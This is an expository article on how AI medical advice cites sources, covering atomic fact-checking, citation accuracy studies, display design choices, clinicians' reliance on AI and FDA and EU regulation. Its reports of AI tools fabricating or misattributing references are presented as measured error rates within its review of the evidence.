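The explanation could also compare the recommended treatment with the main alternatives, as Fok and Weld's example of the three exits suggests. This carries a risk, because the list of possible diagnoses in the radiology experiment made doctors much more likely to follow wrong advice. But GPT-4 wrote the justifications in that list itself. If each alternative came with its own guideline passage, a doctor could check the comparison instead of relying on the AI's ranking, although none of these experiments tested such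 a display.

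## How the format differs from a source citation

Unlike an AI's own explanation, a source citation gives the doctor text that the AI didn't write. To use it, she has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the advice. In atomic fact-checking, software finds a passage for each statement in the advice and checks whether the passage supports it before she reads anything.

Citations also can't show when a source contradicts the advice. AI systems cite sources that are meant to support their advice, so in the invented prostate cancer case, a citation of the urology guideline would look the same beside "six months" as beside "two to three years". A FALSE mark shows the doctor at a glance that there may be a problem.

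### From a link to a verdict

Some citations only name a document, while others put the relevant text next to each sentence. The more precise the citation, the less work the doctor has left:

| Step | What the doctor gets in the prostate cancer case | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a document | The name of the urology guideline | Find the recommendation and compare it with the advice |
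| Link to a page | The page on high-risk localized disease | Find the sentence and compare it |
| Quoted passage | "in combination with long-term androgen deprivation therapy" | Work out which parts of the advice the quote covers |
| Passage for each sentence | The full recommendation, next to the sentence about radiotherapy and six months of ADT | Compare every detail in the sentence |
| Passage and verdict for each fact | FALSE next to the six-month statement, with "two to three years" | Confirm the verdict |

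Checking a source citation can go wrong at every step, and the cited document may not exist. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of AI advice on surgery for a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers looked up every reference. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, were real. The reviewers couldn't find 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references and classed them as fabricated. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 references were fabricated, but 34 mentioned a guideline only in general terms, so a doctor would have to search the whole document.

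Page links are more dependable when the AI can only cite a fixed set of documents. *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes such a chatbot. In 30 of 32 answers that cited a source, the content was at the cited location, and in the other two it was elsewhere in the documents.

Software can easily check that a quotation is genuine, but a genuine quotation may not prove the claim it accompanies. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) had three models read the abstracts of 200 cancer trials, determine whether each trial accepted patients with localized cancer, metastatic cancer or both, and copy a supporting quote from the abstract. For each model, at least 96% of the quotes appeared word for word in the abstract. But when AI judges saw only a model's answer and its quote, they rated the quote sufficient in 48% to 79% of cases, depending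 on the answering model and the judge.

Even a quote that fits the answer can mislead if the source is incomplete. In seven of the trials, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, although the full article showed that patients with localized disease could also take part. A model could therefore give the wrong answer and support it with an accurate quote. An accurate quote can also mislead in the prostate cancer case. The quote in the table comes from the guideline and supports giving ADT, but it leaves out the duration, which the AI got wrong.

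Citing a passage for each sentence narrows the search, but a sentence may still combine right and wrong details. The guideline supports both treatments in the AI's sentence, so a doctor who glances at the passage may think it also confirms the duration.

Splitting the sentence removes this ambiguity, and the verdict draws her attention to the duration. However, the verdict can be wrong, and Vladika and colleagues' system ranked the right passage first for only three in four facts.

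### How often citations support the text

*SourceCheckup* was an early large test of medical citations. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the system split each AI answer into statements and checked them against the sources the AI had provided. This is close to atomic fact-checking, except that the AI chose the sources. The researchers tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. A significant proportion of the web addresses given by four of the models didn't work.

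The fifth model used RAG and searched the web before answering, which solved the problem of broken links. But according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a discussion of health misinformation that reviews these results, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when they came from models with RAG.

Two measurements from the second half of 2026 show how much the results now depend on the system and the questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September, they entered 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI published. A small model judged whether the cited pages supported each statement. After correcting for this model's errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the cited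 statements they could check had support, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%.

In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that instruction.

Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, found that sources supported ChatGPT's claims much better. They put the same 61 patient questions to ChatGPT in December 2024 and August 2026, and asked for references after each answer. Two urologists compared every source with the claims attributed to it. In 2026, only six sources, or 2.6%, did not support their claims at all.

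| System | What the researchers counted | Share with full support |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, December 2024 | Cited sources | 80.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Cited sources | 86.4% |
| Google AI Overviews, September 2026 | Cited statements | 56.7% |

These results don't mean that ChatGPT cites better than Google. The testicular cancer questions covered the topics of a standard patient leaflet, while many HealthBench questions are long and complicated, and support in the overviews fell as the questions became more complex. The units also differ, because one source can support several statements and one statement can cite several sources. Finally, the small model was stricter than people, finding support for 54% of a sample of 100 statements, compared with 67% for human coders.

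Neither percentage includes claims without a citation. In Google's overviews, uncited claims made up another 20.8% of all statements. About 9% of the overviews cited nothing, and this was more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). This is probably partly because the questions were long. Among short questions, only 5.8% of overviews lacked citations, and those cases were less concentrated in high-risk topics.

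A source's reputation is a poor guide to whether it supports a claim. Between Ekenci and Altan's two tests, the share of high-quality sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed articles, rose from 77.4% to 96.9%. The share that fully supported their claims rose much less, and this smaller rise could be due to chance. Yet doctors may rely on reputation. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, physicians described checking an AI's references by considering the source's reliability and methods, which gave them a sense of security.

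Well-supported answers may not be better answers. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against physicians' criteria and found no relationship between these grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because the AI writes the answer from what it learned in training and then looks for pages that match. The grades also depend heavily on omissions, which accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and a citation can't supply advice that the answer leaves out.

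### A trial of references with previews

UroBot, the urology chatbot described earlier, shows what better citations can achieve. Its previews of the source text put it near the middle of the steps from link to verdict. For *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, 30 urologists compared it with ChatGPT in a randomized study with ten rounds of urological cancer cases:

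| What the urologists assessed | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the recommendation | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of the sources | 84% | 35% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the urologists also preferred UroBot for trust. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or didn't exist, and 83% didn't identify a specific section. UroBot's citations all matched the guideline down to the subsection and page.

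This is good evidence that urologists prefer precise references, but not that the references improved their decisions. UroBot gave better recommendations as well as better citations, and urologists may have trusted it for either reason. To isolate the effect of the citations, the researchers would have needed to show the same answers with and without them. The ten cases also cover only a small part of urological cancer care.

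Verifiability is also hard to rate. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared four AI systems' answers to real questions from doctors. When two physicians judged the same pair of answers, their agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) was 0.09 on which was easier to verify, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 on accuracy, usefulness, source quality and completeness.

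The researchers had also randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians to see the answers without citations. These physicians still rated OpenEvidence best for source quality, by a wider margin than on any other measure. They couldn't have opened the sources, so they must have judged from the text, perhaps by which studies it mentioned. A high rating for sources or verifiability therefore doesn't mean anyone has verified the answer.

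### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues, some of whom also worked on UroBot, studied what doctors do after reading the cited text. They built CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the results are enough, and searches again if not, for up to three rounds. The answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

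The study included 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For every question, the physician:

1. chose an answer without help;
2. saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer;
3. kept or changed the original answer.

Software highlighted the relevant sentences without being given CORA's answer. The researchers hid the names of the sources, so the physicians had to judge the text rather than a guideline's reputation. They also asked the physicians to rate support separately from whether they thought CORA was right.

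Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right, almost five times as many as they changed from right to wrong.

Three physicians rated the passages cited for 192 questions and judged 60.6% of them supportive. For 80.2% of the questions, at least two of the physicians found at least one supportive passage. CORA answered 92.9% of those questions correctly, compared with 65.8% of the rest.

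So support predicted accuracy here, unlike in Google's overviews. CORA had instructions to answer only from the passages it retrieved, which came from dermatology guidelines and a textbook instead of the open web. Its answers were also single choices, either right or wrong, so omissions couldn't lower the score.

But an answer could be wrong even when a passage seemed to support it. Based on the percentages, CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and for 11 of those, most of the physicians who rated the question found a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.

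Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions where following CORA could make the difference between right and wrong:

| Situation | What the physician should do | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | Keep the original answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

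When physicians saw support for a correct answer, they were more than twice as likely to adopt it. When they saw support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 without apparent support.

The groups in the second row are very small. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. They don't overlap, so there is probably a real difference between the groups, but its size is very uncertain.

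It is also unclear how much of the difference the citations caused. The physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages. A physician who already doubted her first choice might have been both more convinced by CORA's passages and more willing to change her mind. Some questions may also have had an especially tempting wrong answer, which would make both the passage and CORA's choice look right.

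No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the cited passages made physicians more or less likely to follow wrong advice than the answer alone would have. Some of the overall improvement may have come from physicians thinking about each question a second time. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in AI answers, but those participants were not experts.

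In the table's 75 decisions without apparent support, CORA was right 50 times, and the physicians rejected 33 of those correct answers. They treated missing support as a sign that the answer was wrong, although CORA was right twice as often as they were in these decisions.

### What a verdict adds and what it takes away

Chanda and colleagues suggest that future systems should show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. A verdict on each fact is one way to do this, since a good checker would mark "six months" FALSE even though the passage is about the right treatment.

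The verdict also saves work. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that checking citations is an extra task after the reader already has a convenient answer, and that many people lack the time or knowledge to do it. Doctors have the knowledge but often lack the time. The CORA study was manageable partly because highlighting directed physicians to the relevant sentences. Its designers expected a session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question, but each question had only one short answer to check, while a treatment plan with 13 atomic facts would need 13 comparisons.

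Atomic fact-checking also makes missing support easier to see. Google's overviews cited 8.5 sources on average when they cited any, and a reader who sees that many links may not notice that one sentence has none. In a list of atomic facts, the advice to keep the child awake would have its own row, where a system that allowed a "not addressed" verdict could show that no source covered it.

On the other hand, a doctor who accepts the verdict no longer makes the comparison herself, and she may know things that the software doesn't use. In an example from *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a source advises against a drug if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. The AI concludes that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no change in dose. The source doesn't quite support this, because it covers when to avoid the drug, not when to reduce the dose, but a doctor may consider the inference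 reasonable. In a check of 300 cited claims, two physicians and GPT-5.5 agreed on 91.3%. Most of their disagreements involved inferences like this one, which the physicians accepted 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 68%.

The physicians' leniency isn't always an advantage. Some patients with values just above 30 may need a lower dose of a drug that is unsafe below 30, and a strict checker would be right to reject a claim that they don't. But a doctor who reads the passage can decide whether the inference from it is safe for her patient. She may also notice an exception, the strength of the recommendation, or an alternative treatment in the next sentence, none of which a TRUE mark shows.

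Her own comparison can also fail, and the CORA figures allow a rough estimate of how often. The physicians found no supportive passage for 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, so reading the citations would have exposed 54% of the errors. They also found none for 25 of its 168 right answers, a false alarm rate of 15%. Outside its validation set, the Munich checker had a similar sensitivity, 46% to 52%, but a false alarm rate of about 1% or less. The tasks were very different, and some of CORA's right answers may have lacked a supportive passage. Still, these figures give no reason to assume that a doctor's reading catches far more errors than the software does.

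Using both could work much better than using either one. If the checker misses half of the errors, the doctor misses 11 in 24 of those that remain, and the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{11}{24} \approx 0.23$$

A doctor who accepts every TRUE mark without reading the passage would let through the full 50%. Even a careful reader is unlikely to reach 23%, because passages that mislead the software, such as the one on intermediate-risk disease, can also mislead her.

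## Choices in the display

Whether a doctor reads the passages depends partly on how the software presents them. Once each fact has a verdict, the designer has to decide whether to show errors or repair them, how many facts to mark, and where to put the evidence.

### Show the error or repair it

The Munich system rewrites the facts it marks FALSE, then rewrites the whole answer. A designer could present the result in three ways, illustrated here with the wrong duration from the prostate cancer case:

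| Display | Recommendation on screen | Row about the duration |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only | "six months" | Six months: FALSE, with the guideline passage |
| Silent repair | "two to three years" | Two to three years: TRUE |
| Visible repair | "two to three years", highlighted as a change | Original: six months, FALSE. Correction: two to three years, with the guideline passage |

Silent repair gives the doctor a better answer in a short list, and the doctor can't accidentally copy a wrong number that has been replaced. In the tumor board cases, about 74 of the 519 facts were wrong before repair and about 42 were wrong after it: the 40 that the checker missed, roughly one failed correction, and roughly one correct fact that the rewriting made false.

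The drawback is that the doctor sees almost only TRUE marks. In Vladika and colleagues' tests, three rounds of rewriting removed every FALSE mark. A repaired tumor board list would therefore be marked TRUE throughout, although about 1 in 12 of its statements would still be wrong. The list for an easy guideline question would look the same, with only about 1 in 40 statements wrong.

The missing FALSE marks would have helped the doctor distinguish the two. At least one appeared in 80% of the tumor board answers, but in only 12% of the test answers. If a hospital asked equal numbers of both kinds of question, the chance that an answer with a FALSE mark belonged to the harder kind would be

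$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.12} \approx 0.87$$

With silent repair, the doctor would have only the 50% she started with. She would not know that the AI's answer for this patient had needed repair, which is a good reason to read the other rows more carefully.

Showing the repair preserves that sign and lets the doctor undo a bad correction. The checker sometimes flags a correct fact, and the rewriting then makes it false. If the repair is silent, the doctor sees only the false replacement, marked TRUE. With GPT-4o, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged facts false in the tumor board cases, or about one fact, and none in the other sets. On the validation set, the figure was 30% for Gemma 3 27B, 44% for MedGemma 27B and 50% for Llama 3 70B. MedGemma was otherwise the best checker in that comparison.

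Showing corrections takes more space and keeps the wrong number on the screen, so the designer should at least cross that number out. None of the user studies below compared visible corrections with silent ones. The argument for showing corrections therefore depends on the checker's error rates, which are high enough to make it strong.

### Mark every fact or only the failures

Marking only the statements that fail the check draws attention to likely problems and leaves the rest of the text easy to read. But the doctor can't tell whether an unmarked statement passed or was never checked. Marking every statement removes that ambiguity, but it also puts a reassuring label on every error the checker missed.

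Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, compared both options in an early study at IBM. They showed 104 employees an answer about Beyoncé's films, along with a Wikipedia paragraph that contradicted about half of it. The researchers had written the answer and assigned the scores by hand, so the marks were always right. Participants first saw the answer without marks, then in several marked versions, and rated each from 1 to 7:

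| Display | Trust in the AI system | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Every phrase colored, from red (false) to green (true) | 3.31 | 4.74 |
| Only low-scoring phrases colored | 3.22 | 4.53 |
| A number on every phrase | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Reference numbers linking the answer to the source | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Relevant parts of the source highlighted | 3.23 | 3.81 |

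Every marked version significantly raised trust. Participants also rated accuracy as significantly easier to judge when every phrase was colored, but harder to judge with either source display. They preferred color on every phrase to color on only the failures. But when the marks applied to single words, coloring only the failures got the highest rating for ease (4.88). The differences among the three ways of showing scores were small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't settle which is best.

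The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because half of the answer was wrong. Most participants had noticed problems from the start, and their trust rose when the marks confirmed those problems. The 17 who had rated the unmarked answer as fairly accurate lowered their trust after seeing the marks. A doctor who had overlooked the six-month error should also lower her trust, but she would have no reason to if the system repaired the error silently.

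Do and colleagues didn't measure whether participants found more errors, and perfectly accurate marks are a best case. If a checker misses half of the errors, a green TRUE beside every remaining statement makes those statements look more reliable than they are. A designer could make FALSE prominent and give the other checked statements a small gray label, such as "passage agrees". The doctor would still know which statements the software had checked, and the label wouldn't overstate what the check can support.

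### Put the passage beside the fact or behind a click

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested what people can do with source links as well as how they feel about them. Their display puts an AI-written summary next to a doctor's note. When the reader moves the cursor over a phrase in the summary, the display highlights the matching passage in the note. A language model splits the summary into small claims and links them to passages in the note, so the method resembles atomic fact-checking without the verdicts on each claim.

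Twenty people, mostly from a patient advisory council, answered questions about notes and summaries. They had the links for half of the questions. Some summaries contained real hallucinations, and the researchers wrote questions that readers could answer only by noticing the conflict with the note:

- With hallucinations in the summary, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them. The average time fell from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes.
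- With summaries that experts had verified, it rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that precise links help people find errors, although the conditions were favorable. The notes were only about 300 words long, and the questions directed readers to the relevant part, whereas a doctor with a treatment plan has no such question to guide her.

Participants did far better with the links, but they were no more confident and found the tasks no easier. Ratings of ease can therefore miss a large improvement in performance, so the low ease ratings for source displays in Do and colleagues' study don't prove that those displays were unhelpful. Participants in that study still preferred the source displays to an answer without marks. Do and colleagues also showed all their annotations at once, which some participants found overwhelming, while Kambhamettu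 and colleagues highlighted one matching passage at a time.

Links can also be wrong. Experts reviewed 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. A missing link was useful because it suggested that the claim had no basis in the note.

The links also worked in the other direction. Readers could hold a key to highlight every part of the note that the summary covered and see what it left out. A guideline display could reveal omissions in the same way, which an ordinary list of verdicts can't do. For example, if the page on hormone therapy included advice about protecting the patient's bones and the AI had omitted it, that advice would stay unhighlighted and the doctor might notice.

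Requiring a click doesn't necessarily stop people from reading. In Warren and colleagues' experiment on general claims, the evidence opened in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside websites. The tasks differed, and Warren's participants were paid to evaluate claims, but the gap is large enough to favor keeping the passage on the same screen.

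The display should also name the guideline and its edition. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from its style and use of statistics. A doctor shouldn't have to guess whether a passage comes from the current guideline or one that is seven years old.

Leaving passages out saves space, but the doctor can't confirm any verdict without searching the guideline herself. The most practical compromise is to show the decisive sentence beside each FALSE mark and beside the statements that could do the most harm, and put the other passages one click away. The passage the software ranks first is sometimes the wrong one, so the second and third should also be easy to open.

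### Before, after or inside the recommendation

A list above the recommendation shows the doctor which statements failed the check before fluent prose can persuade her, but separate statements are hard to follow before she has read the plan they belong to. A list below the recommendation is easier to understand, but she can more easily skip it.

Marks inside the recommendation avoid both problems. In the prostate cancer case, a red line under "six months" would let the doctor see at once which part of the plan to change. Marks work less well when the splitter has rewritten a statement or drawn it from two sentences, because no single phrase matches the fact. The software can then underline the nearest words and link them to a row in a full list.

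Do and colleagues put marks or links inside the text, as did Kambhamettu and colleagues, but neither group compared the three positions. When Kambhamettu and colleagues' participants studied their own medical notes, six began with the summary and five with the note. It would make sense to let doctors begin with either the recommendation or the list.

Timing matters as well as position. In a technique called cognitive forcing, users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The doctor would enter "two to three years" first, so she would notice that the AI's "six months" was different. The software would have to hide her answer from the AI, which might otherwise agree with it. Answering first takes extra effort, so the technique may suit only a few important decisions, such as the choice and duration of treatment.

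Fact-checking also takes time. A system could show the recommendation at once and add the marks as they arrive, but a hurried doctor might act before a FALSE mark appeared. For drugs, doses and durations, it would be safer for the system to wait for the verdicts before showing them.

### Total scores and confidence levels

A total score is quick to read, but it counts a trivial detail and a dangerous dose equally. Harmless padding can also raise it. If four of five statements are TRUE, the score is 80%. Add five correct background facts about prostate cancer, and it becomes

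$$\frac{4 + 5}{5 + 5} = 90\%$$

with the same error still in the plan. After silent repair, it would usually be 100%. A short sentence would be more useful: "One statement contradicts the guideline: duration of hormone therapy."

A confidence level on each fact could help if it were calibrated, so that about 90% of the statements marked 90% confident were correct. Otherwise it can mislead. Warren and colleagues designed an experiment in which the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet participants accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They named certainty as a basis for only 31% of their decisions, so it may have influenced them more than they realized.

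Showing the checker's test results would be less misleading than showing an uncalibrated percentage. The software could state next to a tumor board list that about 1 in 12 statements marked TRUE was wrong in tests on similar cases. This sentence should be short and close to the marks, because the physicians in Hussain's study could barely describe the longer quality information they had just read.

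### What clinicians do with clickable evidence

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied AICare, a system in use at several Chinese hospital departments. AICare predicts a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over time, which test results influenced the prediction, and a short text written by a language model. Clinicians can click a test result to see its history, so the evidence comes from the patient's record rather than from a guideline.

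Sixteen clinicians, from medical students to chief physicians, each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary record. For 12 of them, the researchers could analyze screen recordings:

| Average with AICare | Nine senior clinicians | Three junior clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Times they paged through the list of risk factors | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Times they inspected points on the risk curve | 2.1 | 0.6 |
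| Times they moved between past and current data | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Time per case | 132 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Time per case without AICare | 114 seconds | 111 seconds |

The senior clinicians inspected the evidence significantly more often than the juniors. In interviews, the seniors described testing the AI's reasoning against their own, while the juniors used its summary as a starting point. The differences in time could be due to chance, and three juniors are far too few to represent junior clinicians. But the pattern is worrying because less experienced doctors most need to check the evidence.

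Accuracy showed the same pattern in the one department where the researchers could compare it. With AICare, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among three juniors, but neither change was statistically significant. Confidence rose significantly across all 16 participants, from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5.

The evidence also helped one chief physician catch a mistake in the AI's text, which mentioned a digestive disease although the record showed none. But several clinicians found the charts "messy" or "overwhelming" when they displayed many test results at once. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the overall risk and its three main causes first, with further detail on demand.

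A fact-checking display could use the same layers, but collapsing every row marked TRUE would also hide the errors the checker missed. Statements about the drug, dose and duration should therefore stay visible whatever their verdict.

Layers also matter because clinicians have so little time. The AICare participants spent about two minutes on a whole case. A tumor board list has about 13 facts of 13 words or so. At 240 words per minute, simply reading it would take:

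| What the doctor reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The list alone | 170 | 0.7 minutes |
| The list and a 40-word quote for three facts | 290 | 1.2 minutes |
| The list and a 40-word quote for every fact | 690 | 2.9 minutes |
| The list and a full passage for every fact | 5,110 | 21 minutes |

These times don't include thinking, which can take much longer than reading. Experts in Kambhamettu and colleagues' study needed 10 to 25 minutes to check one 150-word summary against its source, verify the links and propose corrections. A clinician in a busy clinic would have time for three short quotes but not for 13 full passages.

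### What regulators ask

American law gives designers a direct reason to make the evidence easy to review, since independent review is one of the four conditions that keep decision support software from counting as a medical device. The FDA's current guidance, from January 29, 2026, is not binding, but it describes how developers can meet this condition. Several of its recommendations apply directly to a list of atomic facts:

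| FDA recommendation | How the prostate cancer display could follow it |
|---|---|
| Identify the guideline by date or version | Put "EAU 2026" beside each passage |
| Show how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria | Link "grade group 4" to "high-risk localized disease" |
| Point out missing or unknown information | Label the full-bladder statement "not addressed" |
| Put the information that matters most first and make further detail available | Start with the duration, and put longer passages behind a click |
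| Describe the results of validation studies in plain language | State how often a TRUE mark was wrong in tests |

The fourth recommendation is meant to prevent information overload, so developers don't have to show every passage. A silently repaired list could probably meet these recommendations too, because they concern the basis for the advice the doctor receives, not errors in earlier drafts.

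Software that analyzes a patient's scans remains a medical device, even if it explains its advice well. So does software for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. As the National Law Review points out, "time-critical" could describe many situations in health care. A doctor usually has time to read a passage before planning hormone therapy, but often not before treating a patient with sepsis.

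The FDA also considers how automated the software is, since people tend to rely too much on automatic suggestions. But the legal condition is about whether the software is intended to make review possible, not whether each doctor does it. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability tests. A useful test for atomic fact-checking would be to plant errors in claims marked TRUE and count how many doctors open the passage and notice them.

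The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no similar exemption for reviewable software. Under Rule 11 of the 2017 text, software that informs treatment decisions for individual patients is in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Vladika and colleagues suggest that medical chatbots with RAG may belong in Class IIa, but a system that recommends cancer treatment could well fall into a higher class.

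They also describe explainability, traceability and transparency as key requirements under the regulation, and present atomic fact-checking as a way to provide them. The regulation doesn't prescribe a format for AI advice, but it does require manufacturers to reduce the risk that a device's design will lead people to make mistakes. A manufacturer that chose silent repair would have to consider whether a screen full of TRUE marks might lead doctors to stop checking.

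## What the format does to clinicians' trust

Clinicians trust an AI system's advice much more when it is presented with atomic fact-checking. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in cancer care in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of trust. With atomic fact-checking, the share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional ways of making AI transparent also raised trust, but by much less.

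Because the trial was randomized, the display very likely caused the rise. Six of the 11 authors also worked on the Munich checking method, so it would be good for another team to repeat the trial.

### How large the effect is

Adams and colleagues express the size of the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much individual ratings vary:

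$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}}{s}$$

For atomic fact-checking, $d$ was 0.94, so the average rating rose by nearly one standard deviation. If the ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread, the chance that a random rating with the format is higher than a random rating without it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.66) \approx 0.75$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

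| Display | Cohen's $d$ over baseline | Chance of beating a baseline rating |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 50% |
| Traditional method with the smallest effect | 0.25 | 57% |
| Traditional method with the largest effect | 0.50 | 64% |
| Atomic fact-checking | 0.94 | 75% |

A hospital that already uses the best traditional method would gain less from switching to atomic fact-checking than the headline figure. If all these effects have the same baseline and spread, trust ratings are about 0.44 standard deviations higher with atomic fact-checking than with that method. A rating with atomic fact-checking would then be the higher of the two about 62% of the time.

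Adams and colleagues describe the results for the traditional methods as a "dose-response gradient". Clinicians may have trusted the advice more because the fuller displays gave them better ways to check it. But the same gradient would also appear if people trust an answer more when it comes with more supporting material, whether or not they read that material.

The trial's abstract leaves out several details that would help to separate these possibilities. The most important is whether any of the recommendations were wrong. The abstract also omits what each comparison group saw and the wording of the trust question, which matters because "I trust this recommendation" is a weaker commitment than "I would prescribe this". It describes claims linked to guideline documents but doesn't mention verdicts, so it is unclear whether the clinicians saw TRUE and FALSE marks and, if they did, whether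 any were FALSE.

### Trust that follows correctness

Higher trust is good for patients only if it goes to correct advice. Suppose that one in five recommendations in such a trial were wrong. An average of 66.5% could then come from two very different groups of clinicians:

| | Trust in right recommendations | Trust in wrong recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians tell them apart | 80% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
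| Clinicians can't tell them apart | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |

The rise could still be useful in the second case. If four in five recommendations are right and only 27% of clinicians trust them, a lot of good advice goes unused. But a display that raises trust in all recommendations also raises trust in the wrong ones.

The right amount of trust also depends on whether the question is about individual statements or the whole plan. A doctor could reasonably trust most of the statements in a Munich tumor board answer but not the plan they make up.

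To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to observe decisions. In their study of the dermatology assistant CORA, Chanda and colleagues used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the doctor switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the doctor kept a right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

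Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians who used CORA scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were selective but far from the ideal of 100% on both.

These measures leave out the cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. This omission hardly matters for most displays, because an AI that agrees with the doctor gives her no reason to change her mind, but a fact-checker could help in these cases. If the doctor of the man with prostate cancer also believes that six months of ADT is enough, a FALSE mark may be the only warning she gets. A study of the format should therefore also count right and wrong final decisions.

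### Trusting less and accepting anyway

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and decisions in the same people. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 invented cases with AI recommendations, 10 of them correct and 11 deliberately wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it was, and how likely they were to act on it.

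After adjustment for other factors, these ratings averaged 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations, so the participants apparently sensed a problem. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. Overall, 66% of their decisions were correct, even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

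This was a small pilot study, and most of the participants were nurses, who don't usually make such decisions alone. The researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, so the true acceptance rate could be slightly higher. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer decisions from ratings, because a display could clearly lower clinicians' trust in wrong advice without stopping them from following much of it.

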